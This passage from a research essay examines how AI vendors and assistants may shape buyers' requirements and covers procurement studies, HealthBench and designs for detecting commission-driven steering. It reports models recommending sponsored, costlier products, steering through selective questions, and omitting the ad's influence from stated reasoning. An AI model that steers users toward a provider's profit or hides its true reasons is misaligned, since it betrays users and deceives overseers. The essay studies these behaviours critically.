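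Nine people is a very small sample, and all of them had experience building products with language models. No comparison group graded a different model's answers, which would have shown more directly whether people's criteria depend on the system they are judging. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adjusting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more students' work. Their view is plausible, but sessions of about an hour can't establish whether the criteria would eventually have settled.

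Szymanski and colleagues (2024) compared criteria from subject experts, lay users and language models, and examined how criteria changed after people saw outputs. They recommend involving experts early. An organisation that did so would also have a record of what its experts wanted before the product could affect them.

### Who tells public buyers what to ask for

Public bodies are easier to study than companies because they have to document much of their purchasing. In a formal purchase, a city describes its needs in a request for proposals, and staff score the bids. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities, reports that American cities get most of their AI in other ways. Staff bought cheap tools with purchasing cards, signed up for free ones, accepted donations or joined a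 contract that another government had already negotiated. A city that gets AI in these ways may never write its own specification. Suppliers also added AI features to software that cities already used, and staff sometimes struggled to turn them off.

Sales representatives strongly influenced what staff believed AI could do, largely through demonstrations that resembled sales pitches. Vendors often did not volunteer basic information. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk that it would give people false answers. Accuracy could be left out of that team's requirements without anyone lying, just as nobody lied to the bicycle company about technical advice.

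English councils depend on suppliers in much the same way. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on interviews with 29 people from 19 organisations and a workshop with 17. Councils relied on suppliers to explain the technology and often to evaluate it after purchase, which left suppliers to "mark their own homework". Some suppliers exaggerated how widely and successfully other councils used their products, which they could do because councils shared so little information with one another.

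Vague goals give suppliers more influence over what buyers ask for. The Institute had earlier reviewed 16 pieces of British guidance and legislation on such purchases and found more than 50 terms for social benefit. The Local Government Association's guide *Responsibly buying AI* cites the Institute's work and concludes that staff need more help to question AI companies properly.

Buyers can try to solve this by writing the questions themselves. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, produced a form with 23 questions for vendors about their systems. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). Vendors did best at describing what their products were for. Twenty-one of the 39 forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure. None of the reported evaluations used publicly available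 data.

The researchers also interviewed 19 vendors and officials, and many of the vendors treated the form as a chance to advertise. Asked about performance, several described business benefits instead, such as a 70–90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. An official who compares such answers can rank products by speed but not by accuracy, so speed may decide the purchase even though the form asked for more. One official, however, told the researchers that they didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem, which is reasonable for someone who can check whether the problem has been solved.

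Some cities did resist. Johnson and colleagues describe an IT director who refused to buy a product because the vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary". Another city devised its own measures for a gunshot detection system after the vendor supplied none. Staff found it easier to refuse a product when their city had given them authority to block purchases.

These studies provide good evidence that public buyers depend on vendors for information, and weaker evidence that vendors change what buyers want. The American researchers found their cities partly through personal contacts, and their sample leans towards large cities. Interviewees may also have preferred to blame a vendor for a purchase that went badly. A small town that had no view on chatbots before a salesperson called may have formed one from accurate information.

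### What US federal rules protect

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most purchasing by US federal agencies. For commercial products, its section *12.202 Market research and description of agency need* (2026) makes market research the foundation for an agency's description of its need, so officials look at what is on sale before they finish writing that description. This stops them from paying for a custom version of something they could buy ready-made, but it also gives sellers an early chance to shape the description.

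In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added rules for AI in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22). OMB tells agencies to bring together staff with different expertise, such as law, privacy and technology, when they identify requirements. When an agency independently evaluates a system, it must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to these data, so that it can't tune the product to the test.

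The memo leaves vendors some influence over the standard. An agency may let the vendor do the testing if it monitors the work closely and gets results detailed enough to verify, where practicable. An agency that finds it hard to define performance measures in advance may negotiate them with the vendor. The rules also exempt common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text.

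The mixed team of staff is the main protection for the requirements, which secret test data do not protect. But the team's members may have learned about AI from the companies that want to sell it to them.

A second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers large language models. Its two criteria, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, came from an executive order by President Trump rather than from vendors. But much of the evidence that a model meets them comes from its developer. At a minimum, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users and a way to send feedback. Developers normally write the first two. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own tests for bias. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for allowing vendors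 to evaluate themselves.

A third memo, OMB's *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026), adds to the pressure on agencies to require what vendors already sell. It applies to purchases of every kind. An agency that wants a non-commercial product needs a senior official's approval, and for large purchases it must explain to OMB why it isn't buying a commercial one. OMB argues for this on the grounds that non-commercial contracts made up more than two-thirds of reported federal contract spending in 2024, including over $130 billion for common services.

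A hypothetical benefits office wants a chatbot that can explain to claimants why the office refused their applications. The chatbots on the market answer only general questions. Officials can ask for approval to commission something different, or they can drop the requirement and buy a product this month. Dropping it may be sensible if a letter explains refusals just as well. If not, claimants lose help that the office had correctly decided they needed, and its later evaluation of the chatbot won't record the loss.

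### HealthBench

A buyer without the time or knowledge to write criteria can use a published test instead. AI developers write some of the best-known ones, including HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and that OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors across 60 countries.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scores AI replies against criteria that doctors wrote for each conversation. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for undesirable content, and a reply's score is the share of the available positive points that it earns. Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the doctors award 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking whether the pain has spread, and deduct 8 for advising the user to wait until morning. A reply that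 only tells the user to call an ambulance earns 10 of the 15 available points, or 67%.

Doctors contributed substantially to HealthBench, so it does not only reflect OpenAI's own preferences. But OpenAI recruited the doctors and decided what kind of test they would contribute to. A hospital that adopts HealthBench as its standard also adopts those decisions.

| Decision | Who made it | What the hospital inherits |
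|---|---|---|
| What to test | OpenAI | Written replies in conversations, with no measure of whether patients follow the advice or recover |
| What a good reply contains | The doctors, one conversation at a time | Medical judgement from many countries, which may not match local services or guidelines |
| Whether a reply meets a criterion | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model | Any blind spots the model has. Arora and colleagues found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another |
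| How to combine the results | OpenAI's formula and the doctors' points | A single score that may not reflect the hospital's priorities |

The weight given to each criterion can decide which product wins. If one assistant meets 80% of the criteria for completeness and 60% of those for accuracy, while another meets 50% and 75%, the first wins by 70 to 62.5 when both categories count equally. A hospital that wants brief, reliable answers before a nurse takes over might count accuracy three times as much as completeness. The second assistant would then win by about 69 to 65.

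When OpenAI released the test, its own o3 model ranked first. o3 might have given the best medical advice, or OpenAI might have built the model and the test around the same idea of a good answer. The ranking alone can't distinguish these explanations. OpenAI also published results that were less flattering to the industry, including its own models. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was a third lower than the average, and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. OpenAI would probably have left those results out if it had wanted only an advertisement.

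Developers can also train models on criteria of this kind, as Gunjal and colleagues did in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). If hospitals adopt the same criteria as requirements, products and requirements will match more closely, but patients will benefit only to the extent that the criteria are good.

There is still a strong case for letting developers write tests. They see how their systems fail across a huge number of conversations, whereas a hospital may see a few hundred before it has to decide. They can also afford to recruit 262 doctors. City employees complained to Johnson and colleagues that vendors reported results on their own private data, which made products impossible to compare. A published test avoids that problem and lets critics inspect every criterion.

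This is a good reason to use developers' knowledge, but not to let them set the whole standard. A hospital can borrow the HealthBench criteria that suit it, change the weights, and add cases from its own wards that no developer has seen. That costs far less than starting from nothing. But somebody at the hospital has to know what is missing, and hospitals without such a person are the most likely to adopt a test unchanged.

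### Drug companies and the doctors they visit

Medicine offers better evidence on whether sellers influence professional buyers. Drug companies send representatives, who often bring lunch, to visit doctors. This practice is called detailing. The companies also reach doctors indirectly by advertising to patients.

The closest parallel to an organisation's requirements is a hospital's formulary, the list of drugs it approves for use. Chren and Landefeld (1994), in *Physicians' Behavior and Their Interactions With Drug Companies*, compared 40 doctors who had asked a university hospital to add drugs to its formulary with 80 who had not. Doctors who had met a company's representatives had about 13 times the odds of requesting that company's drugs. The committee that managed the list would have seen such a request as a colleague's professional opinion. The study can't show that the meetings caused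 the requests, since doctors already interested in a drug have a reason to meet its manufacturer.

Studies of payments have the same weakness but cover far more doctors. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) linked company payments to the prescriptions of nearly 280,000 American doctors. Almost all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting one of four brand-name drugs prescribed it more often, relative to its alternatives, than doctors who had received none. For one antidepressant, the odds of prescribing it over the alternatives were about twice as high. Doctors who received more meals prescribed the promoted drug more still. Companies may have been buying meals for doctors who already preferred their drugs, but it is hard to see why they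 would pay for meals that had no effect.

Restrictions on sales visits provide a stronger test, because a hospital's policy changes on a known date and applies to enthusiasts and sceptics alike. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin et al., 2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 American teaching hospitals that introduced such limits with more than 24,000 similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the change. The average promoted drug's market share, initially 19.3%, fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Unpromoted drugs gained 0.84 points.

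Stricter policies seemed to have more effect. Eleven hospitals restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had a way to enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those eleven, but at only one of the eight hospitals with weaker policies. The hospitals chose their own policies, so those with strict rules may have been changing in other ways too.

The fall of 1.67 points is about a twelfth of the promoted drugs' share, which suggests that visits influenced a modest number of prescriptions. The study doesn't show whether patients did better. Doctors may have lost some useful information about new drugs.

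A city could copy the idea by postponing vendors' demonstrations until its staff have written a first list of requirements. Staff could change the list afterwards, and often should, but they would have to give a reason for each change. The rule would not affect the free tools and automatic upgrades through which much AI reaches cities, because a city can get those without a demonstration.

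## Study designs for detecting induced demand in AI

When a hospital restricts sales visits on a known date, researchers can compare doctors' prescriptions before and after. AI developers also introduce advertising or change their prices on known dates, and they keep records of what users asked for, so researchers can adapt the medical methods to AI assistants. A researcher, developer or regulator could use any of these five designs.

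| Design | Comparison | Data needed | Main assumption | Likeliest way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the provider's earnings | Requests before and after the provider starts to earn more from an option, alongside users for whom its earnings stay the same | Dated requests from both groups over many weeks | Both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend | Something else changes at the same time |
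| Experts against novices | What each group asks for after getting advice | A test of users' knowledge, their requests and details of their tasks | The groups differ only in what they know | Experts have different needs |
| Scripted users | Answers to requests that differ only in the user's stated knowledge | Many repeated answers from the product that consumers use | The assistant treats the statement only as a sign of knowledge | The statement also suggests what the user wants |
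| Switching assistants | The same person's or firm's requests before and after the switch | Records from both assistants, and the reason for switching | The user's wants were not already changing | People switch because their wants have changed |
| Requirements recorded before contact | Changes in the lists of buyers who use the assistant and of buyers who work independently | Dated lists with the weight of each item | The independent group is free of the provider's influence | That influence reaches the independent group indirectly |

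### A change in the provider's earnings

OpenAI has extended ChatGPT's ads from the United States to other countries a few at a time, reaching the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries*, a much larger European launch followed, also only on the Free and Go plans. A researcher could compare users of these plans, before and after ads reach their country, with users of the same plans in countries that don't have ads yet. Subscribers to more expensive plans in the same country, such as Plus and Pro, see no ads and would provide a second comparison. The researcher could measure how often people ask for help choosing something to buy.

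Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't would be a mistake. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to past chats, so the people who see ads were often already thinking about shopping.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) shows the kind of data this design needs. It tracked web use in 945 households that had used ChatGPT anonymously and 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT, for 18 weeks before and 25 weeks after ChatGPT's search feature opened to everyone. Before the opening, the two groups' trends did not detectably differ. Afterward, ChatGPT use rose and ordinary web searches did not detectably fall, but the estimate for web searches was too imprecise to rule out a change of three searches a week in either direction. A study of advertising could miss a moderate effect for the same reason.

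A commission paid by sellers is a cleaner test of induced demand than a change in the price users pay. If a developer starts charging users for each request, it gains from encouraging more requests, but users also have a reason to make fewer. A commission can change what the developer earns without changing what users pay.

Researchers could also use changes in legal liability to detect induced demand. Johnson describes research by Kessler and McClellan that found malpractice reforms reduced spending on heart patients without affecting their health. If one state made AI developers liable for bad advice about medicines, researchers could check whether assistants there began to recommend more tests.

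This design can miss inducement completely if a developer trains one model to encourage shopping and releases it everywhere on the same day, because users in countries without ads would get the same encouragement.

### Experts against novices

A study comparing experts and novices needs a good measure of what people know about the specific choice they face. An accountant who knows tax well may know very little about which AI plan to buy. Judging expertise from the way people write is risky. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), novices taking a test with an assistant's help often pasted in the exam questions word for word, which made their requests look more expert than expected.

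In the same study, novices mainly used the assistant to learn, while experts used it to check answers they already had. If experts have usually made up their minds before they consult an assistant, it will change their choices less than novices' choices, even if it is perfectly loyal to everyone. Experts may also have different tasks, bigger budgets or less patience. The medical studies that compared doctors with other patients had similar problems. Johnson and Rehavi dealt with many of them by also varying what the provider stood to gain.

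### Crossing earnings with knowledge

The strongest of these tests combines the two comparisons. Suppose an assistant advises small businesses on bookkeeping software that comes in a cheap version and a more expensive one. In some regions, the assistant's developer earns a commission on the more expensive version, and in others it earns nothing from either. The figures below are invented.

| Share who ask for the dearer version | Novices | Experts | Difference |
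|---|---|---|---|
| Developer earns a commission | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Developer earns nothing | 20% | 17% | 3 points |

The estimate is (30 − 18) − (20 − 17) = 9 percentage points. Even when the developer earns nothing, novices ask for the more expensive version 3 points more often than experts, perhaps because they want more help. Subtracting this gap leaves the extra difference that appears when the developer earns a commission. If inducement explains all of that extra difference, the commission led about 9 more novices in every 100 to ask for the more expensive version, beyond any effect it had on experts.

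That last condition matters because experts may also defer to the assistant, as doctors may when they are patients. If the commission had raised both groups' requests by 10 points, the estimate would have been zero.

The test also needs many users. With 100 in each of the four groups, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way, so the estimate could easily be 9 points even if the true effect were zero. With 1,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 5 points.

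Even a precise estimate of 9 points could reflect differences between the regions' novices rather than the assistant's influence. Suppose 40% of novices with large businesses want the more expensive version, compared with 10% of those with small ones. If a third of novices in the regions without a commission have large businesses, 20% of novices there will ask for the more expensive version. If two-thirds of novices in the commission regions have large businesses, 30% will ask for it there. This difference alone would account for the novices' side of the result.

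The more expensive version might also be better in the commission regions. Its seller could include free training there, which would attract novices but make little difference to experts. Or the seller might advertise on local radio. If the developer uses different models in the two sets of regions, one model may explain things better to beginners.

A developer can rule out most of these explanations by randomly choosing which users' purchases earn it a commission. The users, products and prices would then be similar in both groups, and the developer could keep the model the same apart from whatever the commission changes.

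Even with random assignment, the commission could have caused the 9-point difference by prompting the assistant to tell people something true and useful. Experts may already know, for example, that the more expensive version files tax returns automatically, while novices learn it from the assistant. To check, the developer could give a random half of the novices in the commission group a neutral comparison of the two versions before they choose. If the share of these novices choosing the more expensive version fell from 30% to about 20%, the assistant's advice had probably depended on their ignorance. If it stayed near 30%, they probably had good reasons for their choice.

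### A placebo outcome

If a developer can't assign commissions at random, a placebo test can show whether the groups already differed. The researcher repeats the calculation on an outcome the assistant could not have affected, such as whether each business chose a more expensive phone contract the year before it first used the assistant.

Suppose 27% of novices and 18% of experts in the commission regions had chosen the more expensive phone contract, compared with 21% and 18% elsewhere. The same calculation gives (27 − 18) − (21 − 18) = 6 points. The assistant can't have caused that difference, so the novices in the commission regions must have differed in some other way, perhaps by having larger businesses. The 9 points for bookkeeping software would then be poor evidence of inducement. The researcher couldn't correct for this by subtracting 6 from 9, because the size of a business may affect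 its choices of phone contract and software differently.

The placebo has to be something that the suspected difference between the businesses would affect. Comparing the owners' shoe sizes, for example, would probably show no difference whether or not the businesses were alike. The owners must also have chosen their phone contracts before they first used the assistant, because getting used to buying premium versions on its advice might lead them to choose a premium phone contract too.

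*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows how a placebo test can prevent a false conclusion. The study examined whether two kinds of help-seeking on Reddit changed after ChatGPT's launch. The placebo estimates centred on zero for informational questions, as they should, but were far from zero for the other kind, so the difference between the two kinds could not be interpreted. Without the placebo test, researchers might have attributed to ChatGPT a change that was already under way.

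### Scripted users

Researchers can avoid many differences between real people by writing the users' messages themselves. The closest study so far is *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), which tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The researchers suggested, but did not require, that each model favour airlines that paid its company a commission. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for particular brands can't explain the results.

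Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. The models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. A researcher could test for inducement by keeping the user's background the same and varying only what the user claims to know, with and without the commission.

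The two versions with no commission are essential, because assistants adapt to expertise even when nobody is selling anything. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models about quitting smoking while posing as 12 different people. Five of the models gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than novices. Claude Sonnet mentioned an average of 4.2 out of seven kinds of fact to novices and 2.7 to experts. The models may have left out the rest because experts were likely to know it already. If an assistant left a premium product out of its answers to experts for the same reason, it would appear to be targeting novices.

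The characters in that study also differed in more than knowledge. One novice was a retired postal worker whose grandchildren wanted them to stop smoking, while the corresponding expert was a retired pharmacist who had never managed to quit, so Yousefi and colleagues don't claim that expertise caused the difference. A better script would use the same person and task throughout and change only one sentence.

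A user who writes "I know the cheap version files tax returns" shows knowledge but may also seem to want the cheap version. The Beijing antibiotics experiments had the same ambiguity. A researcher could add a third script that states the preference without the knowledge, such as "I'd rather buy the cheap version". If that script changed the assistant's answer just as much, the researcher could not attribute the change to knowledge.

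The script also has to continue beyond the first reply, because an assistant can steer a user by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a platform that asks a shopper only about the one feature on which a sponsored product excels. The shopper answers truthfully but has no chance to mention another feature that matters more. The system that makes the final recommendation may have no information about the sponsorship and still pick the wrong product. Researchers should therefore write down beforehand what their imaginary user cares about, and record the assistant's questions as well as its recommendations.

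Many researchers test models through an API, the connection that software developers use, because it is easier than using the consumer website. The two can give quite different results. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions to both at almost the same moment. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12% of the source websites they displayed, and Gemini's shared 15%. Answers also changed when the researchers asked the same question three times. For 27% to 40% of questions, the assistants called a product the best in some answers but not in others. A researcher who asked each question once could mistake this variation for an effect of the user's knowledge.

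*Just Ask for a Table*, which re-examines the flight experiments, warns that small differences in set-up can also matter. Testing on the consumer website raises other problems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that the platform banned some of the researchers' simulated accounts, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes that platforms may treat new accounts differently from long-standing ones. An assistant that stores a year of conversations may also have much more information about a user's weaknesses than a five-minute scripted test would give it.

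Scripts are still a sensible first test because they are cheap and easy to repeat. They show what an assistant tries to do, but researchers need real people to find out whether it succeeds. The commission in the flight experiments was also only a line in the model's instructions. A real developer might build its interests into the training or keep them out of the model altogether.

### People and firms that switch assistants

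Studies of patients who move between regions help separate the effect of the place from the effect of the patient. Studies of users who switch assistants could provide similar evidence. If users ask for more paid extras after moving to an assistant that profits from those extras, and for fewer after moving away from it, the assistant is a more likely cause than the users' fixed tastes, especially if the change begins only after the switch.

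But people choose when to switch assistants. A charity worker who has begun to want finished reports may move to an assistant that is good at writing them. Requests for them would then rise after the switch, even though the new assistant had not created that preference. Records from the months before the switch might show that the change had already begun, but not if the worker never mentioned it to the old assistant.

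Complete switches from one platform to another are also uncommon. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI users, only 17.6% used a single platform. People who use several may move one kind of task and keep the rest where they were. Switchers may not be typical of users in general. About 31% of Claude's users in the survey had switched to it, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) examines whether people stay with one assistant because they like it or because switching is inconvenient. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for hobbies because it already had information about their love of birds. If such a user switched assistants, they would have to explain everything again, so their requests would change for a reason unrelated to induced demand.

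A switch that users did not choose would be better evidence. If a company replaces its assistant because a contract has ended, all its employees change at once, including those who were happy with the old one. Researchers could compare them with employees of similar companies whose contracts ended a year later. They would still have to allow for differences in the two assistants' abilities, since people will ask for more drafts from an assistant that writes well.

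### Requirements recorded before contact

The bicycle company's owner did not write a list of requirements before first talking to the assistant. A study could start by collecting such lists. Suppose 600 small companies are about to buy a customer-service tool. Each writes down what it needs and how much each item matters. Researchers then randomly assign half the companies to consult an assistant whose maker sells these tools. The other half work independently, using their own telephone logs and customer complaints. After a week, both groups revise their lists.

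In a hypothetical example, 60% of the companies in each group list technical advice at the start. By the end, the share has fallen to 40% among companies that used the assistant and to 55% among those that worked independently. The 5-point fall in the independent group shows that some companies drop the item once they think harder about it. Subtracting those 5 points from the 20-point fall in the assistant group gives an estimated effect of 15 points for the assistant.

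To test whether the seller's interest caused those 15 points, the researchers could add a third group that uses the same assistant with no product to sell. If that group also ended at 40%, the assistant's general style of advice would be a better explanation than the seller's interest. The researchers could also record how much each item matters to each company, because a company could keep technical advice on its list but stop giving it any weight.

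Researchers would have to recruit companies early. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) studied a travel platform and found that in 53% of the shopping journeys that included both chat and search, the chat came between searches. These customers had already seen what was for sale when they opened the chat, so a list of what they wanted, written at that point, would not show their preferences from before the platform influenced them.

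Researchers also cannot easily keep the independent group free of an assistant's influence. Its members might consult an assistant at home or copy the list of a competitor that consulted one. This would make the groups more alike and hide some of the effect. Writing a list could also make people reluctant to change it, so the study might underestimate the assistant's influence on buyers who never write one.

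### Evidence of the provider's own view

All five designs can show influence, but McGuire's definition of induced demand also requires that the provider act against its own view of the client's best interests. A doctor's view is usually hidden, but AI developers leave more evidence of theirs in policies, internal tests and the reasoning their models write out before answering.

Published policies are the easiest to find. OpenAI has stated that ChatGPT's answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". If a study showed that a commission changed those answers, the company could hardly deny having promised otherwise. Policies are often dated, so researchers can use the version in force at the time, as Chen and colleagues did in the hospital chatbot trial. In that version, OpenAI instructed its models to give medical information but not definitive advice. The policy was partly meant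 to protect the company legally, so it doesn't show whether the company thought cautious answers were best for patients. Policies are better evidence of what a company was willing to promise than of what its staff believed.

Internal tests can be more revealing. The most damaging evidence would be a dated record showing that a company promoted the more expensive version after its own test found that the cheap one suited novices just as well. OpenAI's expert testers came close to providing such a record in 2025, when some of them reported before the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o that it felt slightly off.

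But companies choose which tests to run and publish. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its advertising trial had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it did not publish the figures or explain how it measured trust. A trust measure could also miss induced demand, because people whose criteria had shifted towards the advertisers' products might trust the assistant as much as before. Results that embarrass the company that publishes them deserve more confidence, such as the finding by Sharma and colleagues that users gave higher ratings to conversations in which Claude might distort their judgment. That paper is evidence of what some researchers at Anthropic had learned, but not necessarily of what the people who decided on the next release believed.

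If a model's written reasoning contains a sentence such as "the cheap version would be enough, but the other one pays a commission", that is strong evidence that the commission affected the answer, though it does not show that anyone at the developer shared the model's assessment. The absence of such a sentence is very weak evidence that the commission had no effect. In the experiment with drug advertisements, models often changed their recommendations after seeing an ad but mentioned it in only about 30% of their explanations. A developer that penalised such remarks during training might also remove them without changing the behaviour.

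It may be more reliable to remove the incentive and see what the system recommends. The drugstore request removed it for the doctors in Beijing, and most of them stopped prescribing antibiotics when the hospital could not profit. A developer could give the same assistant the same request with the commission removed. If it then recommended the cheaper version, the developer would know that the assistant's advice was different when there was nothing to gain. This test would not work if training had built a preference for the more expensive version into the model, because that preference would remain without the commission.

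Outsiders will usually need legal powers to get these records. At the end of August 2026, EU regulators placed ChatGPT in the Digital Services Act's category for the largest search engines. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that this subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers rights of access to data. Regulators should be careful how they use candid internal documents, since a company that expects every worrying test result to end up in court may stop testing. Requiring all developers to run the same test and report the result would reduce that temptation.

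### When there is no outside measure

In medicine, researchers can compare the treatment patients received with their health afterward. Johnson and Rehavi did this with infections after childbirth, and Jacobson and colleagues with survival from lung cancer, which helped show whether the influence of money had helped or harmed patients.

Some uses of AI have similar measures. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and travellers can compare the prices of similar flights. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) compared the local businesses and professionals that AI models recommended with official registers of quality and misconduct. It used 2,010 identical prompts, with web search on or off, and found that search moved recommendations towards providers with better ratings and cleaner records. The same method could show whether a commission moved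 recommendations towards worse providers.

But there is no register of how much of their own writing a charity worker should do. Even if a study showed beyond reasonable doubt that an assistant created the worker's wish for finished drafts, and did so because drafts earned its developer more money, the worker could still be better off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* allows for this in its simulated tests by including cases where the sponsored product is the best one. Even where outside measures exist, they can be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues had the hospital's records of prescriptions, tests and return visits, but still declined to say whether their chatbot had left patients better or worse off overall.

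A regulator may not always need to prove harm. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, like a trustee's duty to a beneficiary, and that a conflict of interest breaches it whether or not anyone is harmed. On that view, evidence that a commission changed the advice could justify action even if every customer liked the software. That evidence would not show whether the customers' satisfaction meant the assistant had served them well. To find out, researchers would still need something like the history standard, with customers reviewing their original requirements and the conversation, and also learning what the developer stood to gain.
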